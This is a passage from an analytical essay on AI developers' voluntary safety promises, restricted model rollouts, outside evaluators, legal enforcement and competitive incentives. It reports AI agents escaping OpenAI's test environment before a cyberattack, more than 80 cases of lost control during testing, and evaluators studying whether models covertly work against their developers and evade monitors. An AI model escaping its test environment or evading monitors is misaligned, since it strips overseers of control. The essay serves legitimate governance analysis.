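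Google vets the organisations in Fairwind and lets only approved teams use the model. Partners may not resell or share their access. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms are similar, but Google was more specific about who would get access next. According to Business Today, paid API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan would get access after the security partners, though the company gave no date. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that Google would first use feedback from the early testers to strengthen Argon's safeguards.

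Reports on those safeguards seem to conflict. Arab News wrote that Argon refuses requests that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described access without guardrails. Most likely, Google trained the ordinary version to refuse and gives Fairwind partners one that does more security work. "Guardrail-free" probably doesn't extend to nuclear weapons, since a security team has no use for help with them.

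Price also affects who can benefit from a restricted model. Google set an introductory price for Argon of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Glasswing participants had to pay $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. If a hospital group used ten million input tokens and one million output tokens to scan its software, the scan would cost $375 with Mythos Preview and $30 with Argon, or $60 after Google's planned increase. These prices don't measure how well each model finds flaws, but a low price makes it easier to bring small organisations into a vetted programme.

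The announcement came one day after Google signed the White House Accord. But Google had set up Fairwind four weeks earlier, so the restriction is better understood as company policy than as a result of the accord.

Google's arrangement with the government is less clear. Google told the press that it was voluntarily giving officials early access to Argon, and BOL News described this as taking part in a government process for pre-release access. That process could be the August framework or Google's CAISI agreement. If it was the framework, Argon is probably the first model that a developer has publicly connected with the finished process, though Google didn't say that officials had designated it a covered model.

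Google has also published more about Argon than most developers do about a restricted model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the Fairwind programme, jailbreak tests and outside safety testing. The report found that AI was automating parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

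### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft has joined more of the testing schemes than Meta has. It agreed to let the Trump administration review its models and made a similar agreement with the UK's AISI. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that rigorous testing was "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft representatives were at the gathering, but the company hasn't said why it didn't sign the Accord.

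Amazon is on the EU list but not on the CAISI or Accord lists. Its role in Glasswing and its report on Fable 5 both concerned another company's models, so neither shows how Amazon would release a dangerous model of its own.

Nvidia signed the Accord and attended the August briefing, but isn't on the EU list. The August framework reportedly excludes open models like Nvidia's, so the company may have attended because it sells the chips that the other developers use, or because officials might include open models later. Nvidia doesn't appear to have explained its absence from the EU code, so that absence can't be recorded in the table as a refusal.

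### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, appears in only one column, the one for the EU code. It signed the whole code, including a safety chapter that lists withholding a model's weights at first as a possible safeguard. If Mistral trains a model with systemic risk, it has to consider whether the risk would remain acceptable with the weights published, and explain its decision to the AI Office. Meta and DeepSeek have made no such promise under the code about their own open-weight models.

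DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have almost empty rows, partly because all four outside schemes in the table are American or European. The table leaves out Chinese schemes, such as the safety commitments that 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed with a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. The three developers' absence from the White House Accord is also unsurprising, since the president's guests were the leaders of American companies.

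CAISI can test a developer's models even without an agreement. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, whose weights it could download. An agreement also lets CAISI test a model before release and discuss the results with the developer.

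## What happens when a voluntary promise is broken

A developer that breaks a promise made under one of the American schemes faces no published penalty, and one that breaks its own policy is accountable first to itself. Other people can still impose consequences, and the table lists the main ways they could do so.

| Means | Who can use it | Against whom | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Journalists, researchers, employees, rivals | Any developer | Frequent |
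| Outside evaluators | Organisations that a developer has let in | That developer | METR at Anthropic since October 2026; OpenAI signed with four organisations in November |
| Consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Companies that do business with the public | An FTC investigation and several state lawsuits |
| Laws on published safety frameworks | State officials | Large frontier developers | An alleged breach in California, with no public sign of a penalty |
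| Contracts and export controls | The federal government | Its suppliers, and developers with foreign users or staff | Twice against Anthropic in 2026, neither time over a broken promise |

### Publicity and past compliance

A broken promise is hard to prove when only the developer has the facts. OpenAI pledged at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety, and Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said it had not kept the pledge. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responded in 2024 by reaffirming it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI allocated its computing resources, so they couldn't tell who was right. A promise about who can use a model is easier to check, because any customer can test whether the public version gives help that the developer promised to restrict.

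A developer can also change a promise before breaking it. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety policy by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully defined the fourth level by then. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level four. But the current policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. The company's main list of policy changes didn't mention that it had dropped the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page showed the change.

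The best systematic evidence on compliance is now dated. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023. They wrote a rubric for each commitment and gave credit for what companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

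A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study measures disclosure at least as much as conduct. Failing to disclose is still serious in a voluntary scheme, because a promise nobody can check puts little pressure on the company that made it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a newer scorecard in December 2025, in which the best grade was a C+. But it graded safety practices in general, so a company could do badly without breaking a promise.

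### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could find breaches that customers can't see. On 15 October Anthropic said that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

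METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can object in public without revealing the withheld text. If METR found that Anthropic had given Mythos to a customer that failed the company's vetting, Anthropic could presumably have the customer's name redacted, but it couldn't stop METR from reporting the failure.

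Anthropic initially wanted different terms from these. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV, cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had since become more open. The publicity may have helped, though the company may already have been moving that way.

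Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

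Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and to leave some unread. The comparison is also weak because banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

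METR has since published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated AI research. Neither section covers which customers get which model. METR's terms would let it look into that, but with six people it has to choose what to review.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for each signatory to have an external auditor by the end of December. The terms differ considerably from Anthropic's and from one another. The table draws on the announcements quoted by thezvi, except where it names another source.

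| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Not clear from the announcement |
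| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to help monitor training runs and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, according to Mother Jones | General findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

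Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

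Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week in August. If the monitoring records show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo finds no records and OpenAI won't confirm the story, readers might learn only that Apollo couldn't settle a question about monitoring.

These terms are better than those of an earlier trial. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

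### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

On 12 September Altman had promised to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with employee-like access. By that standard, the November agreements fall well short.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

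Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an evaluation team. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its judgement with some care. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

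Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's pledge, and got no good answer. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees reluctant to talk to an evaluator.

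OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI has a legitimate worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, but Anthropic has the same worry and still gave METR much wider access, so that worry alone doesn't explain OpenAI's terms. The terms may become broader, but for now Altman has not kept the pledge, and the main consequence has been criticism.

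For restricted rollouts, what evaluators assess matters more than their access to Slack. As thezvi points out, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI admitted unvetted customers to Daybreak, its programme for trusted users, no evaluator would be responsible for detecting it.

### The FTC investigation

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban on deception is more useful for voluntary promises, because a company that advertises an access restriction it doesn't apply may have deceived people. A company that never promised anything about access can't have deceived anyone about it.

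A broken promise is not automatically deceptive, however. The FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affected their choices. If a developer sincerely promised in March to restrict a model and openly changed its mind in June, the March statement was probably not deceptive. If it was still telling customers in July that the restriction was in place, the FTC would have a much better case. The FTC would still have to show that the restriction mattered to customers, which would be easier for a hospital that bought the product partly because the developer said it kept attack tools from criminals than for someone who uses the model to write emails.

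The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. These materials would let officials compare what the companies said with what they did. An unnamed source told Axios that the FTC also wants testimony from top executives.

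ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But for a first deceptive statement, the agency usually has to obtain an order and can seek penalties only if the company later disobeys it. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that at the start of October the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The subpoenas are its latest known step.

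The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which follows up on the Accord, so he is well placed to learn if a company misses a deadline. But he may not want to discredit an agreement that the president signed.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has gone further than the FTC. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, the day the company announced its evaluators. He had served an investigative subpoena in late September as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

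The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community that a court can order someone to stop.

OpenAI's past safety statements are central to the unfair competition claim. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, however, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

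OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His point about other labs has some force as a complaint about fairness, but it is a weak answer to the charge of deception, because other labs' problems don't make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true.

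The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, even an official with subpoena power can struggle to find out what happened inside a developer, so the terms for embedded evaluators matter more.

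California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. With the two named defendants and one violation for each of 80 incidents, it would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If the court instead counted a million misled customers as a million violations, the same formula would give $5 billion. A court order could matter more than either sum if it let a judge supervise how OpenAI tests models.

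No court had ruled on the claims as of mid-November. The suit is about internal testing, but the same reasoning could apply to limits on who can use a finished model. A developer that says only vetted teams can use a capability, while knowing that anyone can, has made a misleading statement about safety.

Bonta may have another means of enforcement. When he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Unlike most promises about frontier models, this agreement was made with a public official who can go to court to enforce it.

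Other states are using similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, partly under its deceptive trade practices law, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By November at least eight states had sued over harm to children and dangerous advice. Separately, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. Press accounts of these suits don't mention a broken promise about who may use a model.

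If courts punish companies for breaking voluntary promises, their lawyers may advise them to promise less. A developer that has said nothing about vetting customers can't be caught misdescribing its practices. Several states have tried to keep developers from staying silent by requiring them to publish a policy.

### State laws on published frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires major developers to publish a safety framework on catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Fortune (2026), they must then follow the framework and may not make misleading statements about whether they do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

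The law therefore makes part of a voluntary policy binding, but the developer still writes the policy. A developer that promises in its framework to give a dangerous capability only to vetted teams could be breaking the law if it ignores that promise, but if it promises only to "consider" restricting access, almost any decision would comply. The developer can also rewrite its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

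The first public dispute came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework required at the High level. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous".

Ambiguity usually helps the company, because a court is less likely to punish a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) warned that a developer could exploit this by writing vague frameworks on purpose. Regulators could ask for clearer wording after each dispute, but SB 53 gives them little power to dictate what the framework says. Bonta's November lawsuit does not bring a separate claim under SB 53, though a claim under the Unfair Competition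 Law can rely on breaches of other laws.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety policies and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 is similar. Having such laws in several states makes it harder for a developer to avoid these requirements by arguing that one state's law doesn't reach it, but Congress could override them all.

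### Contracts and export controls

The federal government can hurt a developer faster than a court can. It can stop buying a company's models, or use export controls to keep foreigners from using them, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

Neither of the US government's main actions against Anthropic punished a broken promise. The June controls were apparently about a jailbreak, and the Pentagon's supply chain designation in March punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction. A developer watching both episodes would learn to stay on good terms with officials, which isn't the same as keeping its promises to the public.

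Contracts could serve the purpose better. A government agency that buys a model could require the developer to keep the model's attack abilities from unvetted customers, and could cancel the contract or sue if the developer didn't comply. This would work only on developers that want the government's business, and only if the agency valued the restriction more than its own access to the model.

### If Heron's developer breaks its promise

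Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, is a large Californian company that has signed the White House Accord. The company's published framework says that only vetted security teams will get the version of Heron that writes attack code. On 1 June, to win back customers, the company quietly removes the filter on attack code for every paying user.

| When | Who might notice | What they could do |
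|---|---|---|
| Late May | An embedded evaluator, if its scope covers release decisions | Warn the company, then publish |
| 1 to 3 June | Customers who ask for attack code and get it | Post the results online |
| The following week | Security researchers and journalists | Compare the results with the framework and ask the company to explain |
| June or July | CAISI, if it is still testing Heron | Tell the developer, and perhaps other agencies |
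| From late summer | California's attorney general | Demand documents, then sue |
| Months or years later | The FTC | Seek an order against misleading statements |

If a developer broke its promise by selling a restricted capability to everyone, customers would probably expose the breach within days. Evaluators would matter more if the developer let one unvetted customer into the restricted programme, because nobody outside would see that. But an evaluator with terms like Transluce's would have no reason to look for it.

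The legal consequences would depend on where the developer made its promise:

- If it was in the framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53.
- If it was only in a blog post, officials would have to show that the post misled people.
- If the developer had rewritten its framework on 31 May and published its reasons, it would probably not have broken SB 53 at all.
- Signing the Accord would add little, because it doesn't cover access.

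The developer might also decide that a penalty is worth paying. If a court treated the whole episode as one violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about every 53 minutes. Losing a customer such as a hospital group that no longer trusted it could cost the developer far more, so publicity might do more than the law to make it restore the filter.

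Restoring the filter would stop new requests, but criminals would keep any attack code that Heron had already written for them.

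## Competitive pressure on developers inside and outside

In that example, Heron's developer dropped its filter to win back customers. Any developer that restricts a model faces the same temptation, which is strongest when a rival sells an equally capable model to everyone. Developers outside a scheme therefore affect which limits the developers inside it can keep without losing too many customers.

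### A game between two developers

Suppose another company finishes a model called Egret at the same time as Heron, and Egret is just as good at breaking into software. Each company must decide whether to restrict its model for 30 days or release it to everyone immediately, without knowing what the other will do. The amounts below are invented and cover only those 30 days.

- A company that restricts its model earns $40 million from vetted customers, or $20 million if its rival releases, because some of those customers leave.
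- A company that releases its model earns $100 million if both release, and $160 million if it is the only one.
- If either model is public, attackers use it, and each company loses $70 million because people trust AI products less.

The table shows each company's profit in millions of dollars.

| | Egret's developer restricts | Egret's developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer restricts | Heron 40, Egret 40 | Heron −50, Egret 90 |
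| Heron's developer releases | Heron 90, Egret −50 | Heron 30, Egret 30 |

Heron's developer makes more by releasing, whatever Egret's developer does. If Egret's developer restricts, Heron's makes 90 by releasing and 40 by restricting. If Egret's developer releases, Heron's makes 30 by releasing and loses 50 by restricting. The same is true for Egret's developer, so both release and make 30 each, although they would have made 40 each if both had restricted.

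Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the game theory term to the AI industry in July, reporting a growing consensus that progress might soon need to slow but that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

Developers sometimes hold back models even when no other developer has promised to do the same. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer with a clear lead risks less by waiting, because its customers have no equal model to switch to. Managers may also care about harm to other people, which the table leaves out.

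### What would change the choice

Membership of a scheme can change these payoffs. Restricting pays if

$$G < pF + M$$

where *G* is the extra profit from releasing early, *p* is the probability of a penalty, *F* is its size, and *M* is the value of the membership benefits that the company would lose.

In the example, the gain *G* is $50 million if the rival restricts and $80 million if it releases. Suppose a company that breaks its promise has an even chance of a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. It would also lose $30 million in government contracts and shared security research. Its expected loss is then $30.5 million, which is less than either gain, so it releases its model.

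The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected loss from releasing early | Choice if the rival restricts | Choice if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.5 million | Release | Release |
| The fine becomes certain | $31 million | Release | Release |
| The fine rises to $60 million | $60 million | Restrict | Release |
| The fine rises to $120 million | $90 million | Restrict | Restrict |
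| The membership benefits rise to $60 million | $60.5 million | Restrict | Release |
| The delay falls to 14 days | $30.5 million | Restrict | Release |

Better detection achieves almost nothing while the fine is so small. A $60 million fine is enough to deter a company from releasing only if its rival restricts too. With a fine of that size, each company does best by copying the other, so both could end up restricting or both releasing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Being able to check on a rival then becomes valuable, which is probably the best commercial argument for embedded evaluators. Amodei called them the key step for verifying any commitment about pace.

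The last row assumes that the gain from releasing early shrinks in proportion to the delay. The gain is then about $23 million if the rival restricts and $37 million if the rival releases. This may help explain why some in the industry wanted a 14-day limit on the government's early access, though a shorter delay gives defenders less time.

A developer outside the scheme has no membership benefits to lose and faces no penalty, so it releases whenever that is profitable. Its releases also make it more expensive for members to hold back their own models. If Heron's and Egret's developers both hold back and a third company releases an equally capable model, each of the two loses customers by waiting, and its gain from releasing could rise from $50 million towards $80 million.

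Concern about harm, by contrast, makes developers more willing to restrict. If the managers of Heron's developer would give up $20 million to avoid helping attackers, they would restrict as long as their rival did, even with the $1 million fine. Few outsiders know how much a company would give up, and its managers may not know until a rival starts taking their customers.

### How long the protection lasts

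A restriction protects people only until someone else releases an equal model. If a developer restricts its model for *D* days and an equal one becomes public after *L* days, defenders get a head start of

$$H = \min(D, L)$$

days. A closed model from a rival can make *L* very short. In AISI's May results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the score that Mythos Preview had achieved on a simulated network attack in April.

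Open-weight models usually take longer to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. AISI's estimate for the same year was four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. If those gaps hold, a 30-day restriction will usually end before an open model catches up, and a restriction with no end date will stop protecting people from the restricted ability within a few months.

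The difference between the four-month and seven-month estimates of the lag can determine whether defenders finish repairs before attackers get an equal model. Suppose defenders get Heron on 1 March and it finds flaws that take a hospital five months to repair, so the hospital finishes on 1 August. With a four-month lag, attackers can download an equal model on 1 July, a month before the repairs are done. With a seven-month lag, they have to wait until 1 October, two months after the repairs are done.

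Either estimate could be wrong for a particular model. Epoch's covers general ability, and an open model can be four months behind overall but equal on one dangerous task. In June, Anthropic found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that had led to the dispute over Fable 5. AISI's estimate is more relevant to hacking but doesn't cover biological weapons. An open model can also do better on published tests than on real software, in which case its scores understate the true lag.

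Restricted rollouts also make it harder to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. If researchers compare open models only with the closed models they can test, they will leave out those that developers are holding back and underestimate the gap.

Restricting a model might even lengthen the lag. Some developers improve their models through distillation, which requires a large number of another model's outputs, and they can't easily collect those from a model that only forty vetted organisations can use. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. But a restricted rollout would protect only the restricted model, and rivals could still learn from the public ones.

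### What pulls an outside developer each way

Developers that haven't joined the limits can win customers that participating developers turn away. OpenAI worried that limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request would shut out developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

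Foreign organisations have another reason to consider other developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Project Glasswing but learned in June that it could no longer have access, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. A European developer could offer such an agency a somewhat weaker model that the US government can't cut off. A security agency that has lost access once has good reason to keep an alternative, though there is no sign that ENISA has replaced Mythos with a rival's model.

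Government contracts can give developers a reason to join a scheme, if agencies prefer companies that take part. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had kept a restriction, makes this incentive less reliable.

Early access is a better reason to join a programme such as Glasswing. It may attract a company like Google, which has a lot of software to protect, more than a small developer with little to protect besides its model.

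Liability could also discourage an outsider from releasing a dangerous model. Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but thought liability would not be enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. As more developers restrict models like Heron, a victim's lawyer could more easily argue that a careful company would have done the same. This argument would have less effect on a foreign developer with few assets that an American court can reach.

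Amodei also wrote that a good reputation helps with recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates had done so. He calls this part of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe.

Mowshowitz liked the idea but worried that some candidates might name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. A rival could then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The only evidence for the effect is Amodei's own account. Still, skilled researchers are scarce, and a developer that loses several of them to a more careful rival has a reason to change even if no law requires it.

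### Whether customers have moved

There seem to be no published figures on how much revenue a developer has lost or gained because of a restricted rollout. The clearest example of a user switching is Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model during the July attack. That was an emergency at one company, and it doesn't show that Hugging Face changed its regular supplier.

Fable 5's 19-day absence in June was the best natural experiment. Weekly sales figures from Anthropic and its rivals could have shown how many customers left and how many returned, but none of the companies appears to have published them. Even those figures would have been limited evidence of how customers respond to restricted abilities, because Anthropic's customers could still use Opus, while customers who need a restricted ability may have no substitute.

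Investors don't seem to have been put off. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News. But investors bought shares in the whole company, so growth elsewhere could easily have hidden a loss from Mythos.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. The delay to Anthropic's next model involves at least some visible sacrifice, since dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has kept some smaller-scale research going, so it will recover part of the lost time.

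### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competition in their safety policies. Under its April 2025 adjustment clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

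OpenAI argues that a rival's release can make OpenAI's own safeguards less useful. If anyone can use Egret to write attack code, blocking the same request on Heron stops only attackers who don't know about Egret. The argument is sensible when the two models are equally capable, but weaker if Heron is even slightly better or if Egret's developer might withdraw its model after a week.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe because the least careful companies would set the pace.

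OpenAI's clause depends on how a rival behaves, so a rival can avoid triggering it by using good safeguards. Anthropic's depends on how capable a rival is, so a rival that caught up would give Anthropic a reason not to pause, even if that rival behaved very responsibly.

Critics object that such promises lapse when competition is fiercest, which is when people most need them. Transformer headlined its report on Anthropic's change "The end of voluntary pauses". Several developers could also each cite another's release as a reason to relax, and end up with weaker safeguards than any of them would have chosen alone. OpenAI's rule that it must stay stricter than its rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

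An adjustment clause can also discourage a rival from releasing early. Suppose the developers of Heron and Egret face the same choice with each new model, and each will stop restricting for good if the other breaks its promise. Ignoring fines and membership benefits, a company that releases early gains $50 million once, then loses $10 million in every later round, because both companies earn 30 instead of 40. If *δ* is the probability that each round is followed by another, keeping the promise pays when

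$$10 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 50$$

or when *δ* is at least 5/6, about 83 percent. Two companies that expect to compete for years could therefore keep restricting without any fine. The threat works only if they can see each other's releases and believe that the other would carry it out. It also fails against a company that is close to bankruptcy, or one that expects its next model to win the race outright.

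Neither policy has yet led to an obvious race to the bottom. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and it does not appear to have announced one. In November it tightened its default limits on cybersecurity work. Anthropic delayed its next model the same month, nine months after dropping the promise to pause. Both companies have been more cautious than their policies require, so they could become less cautious without breaking them.

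### The staff letter and Amodei's plan

Many of the industry's own employees have said they want a way out of this competition. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July with more than 1,200 signatures, including some from senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development.

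The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request and described it as preparation for future coordination. The statement contains nothing about who may use a finished model.

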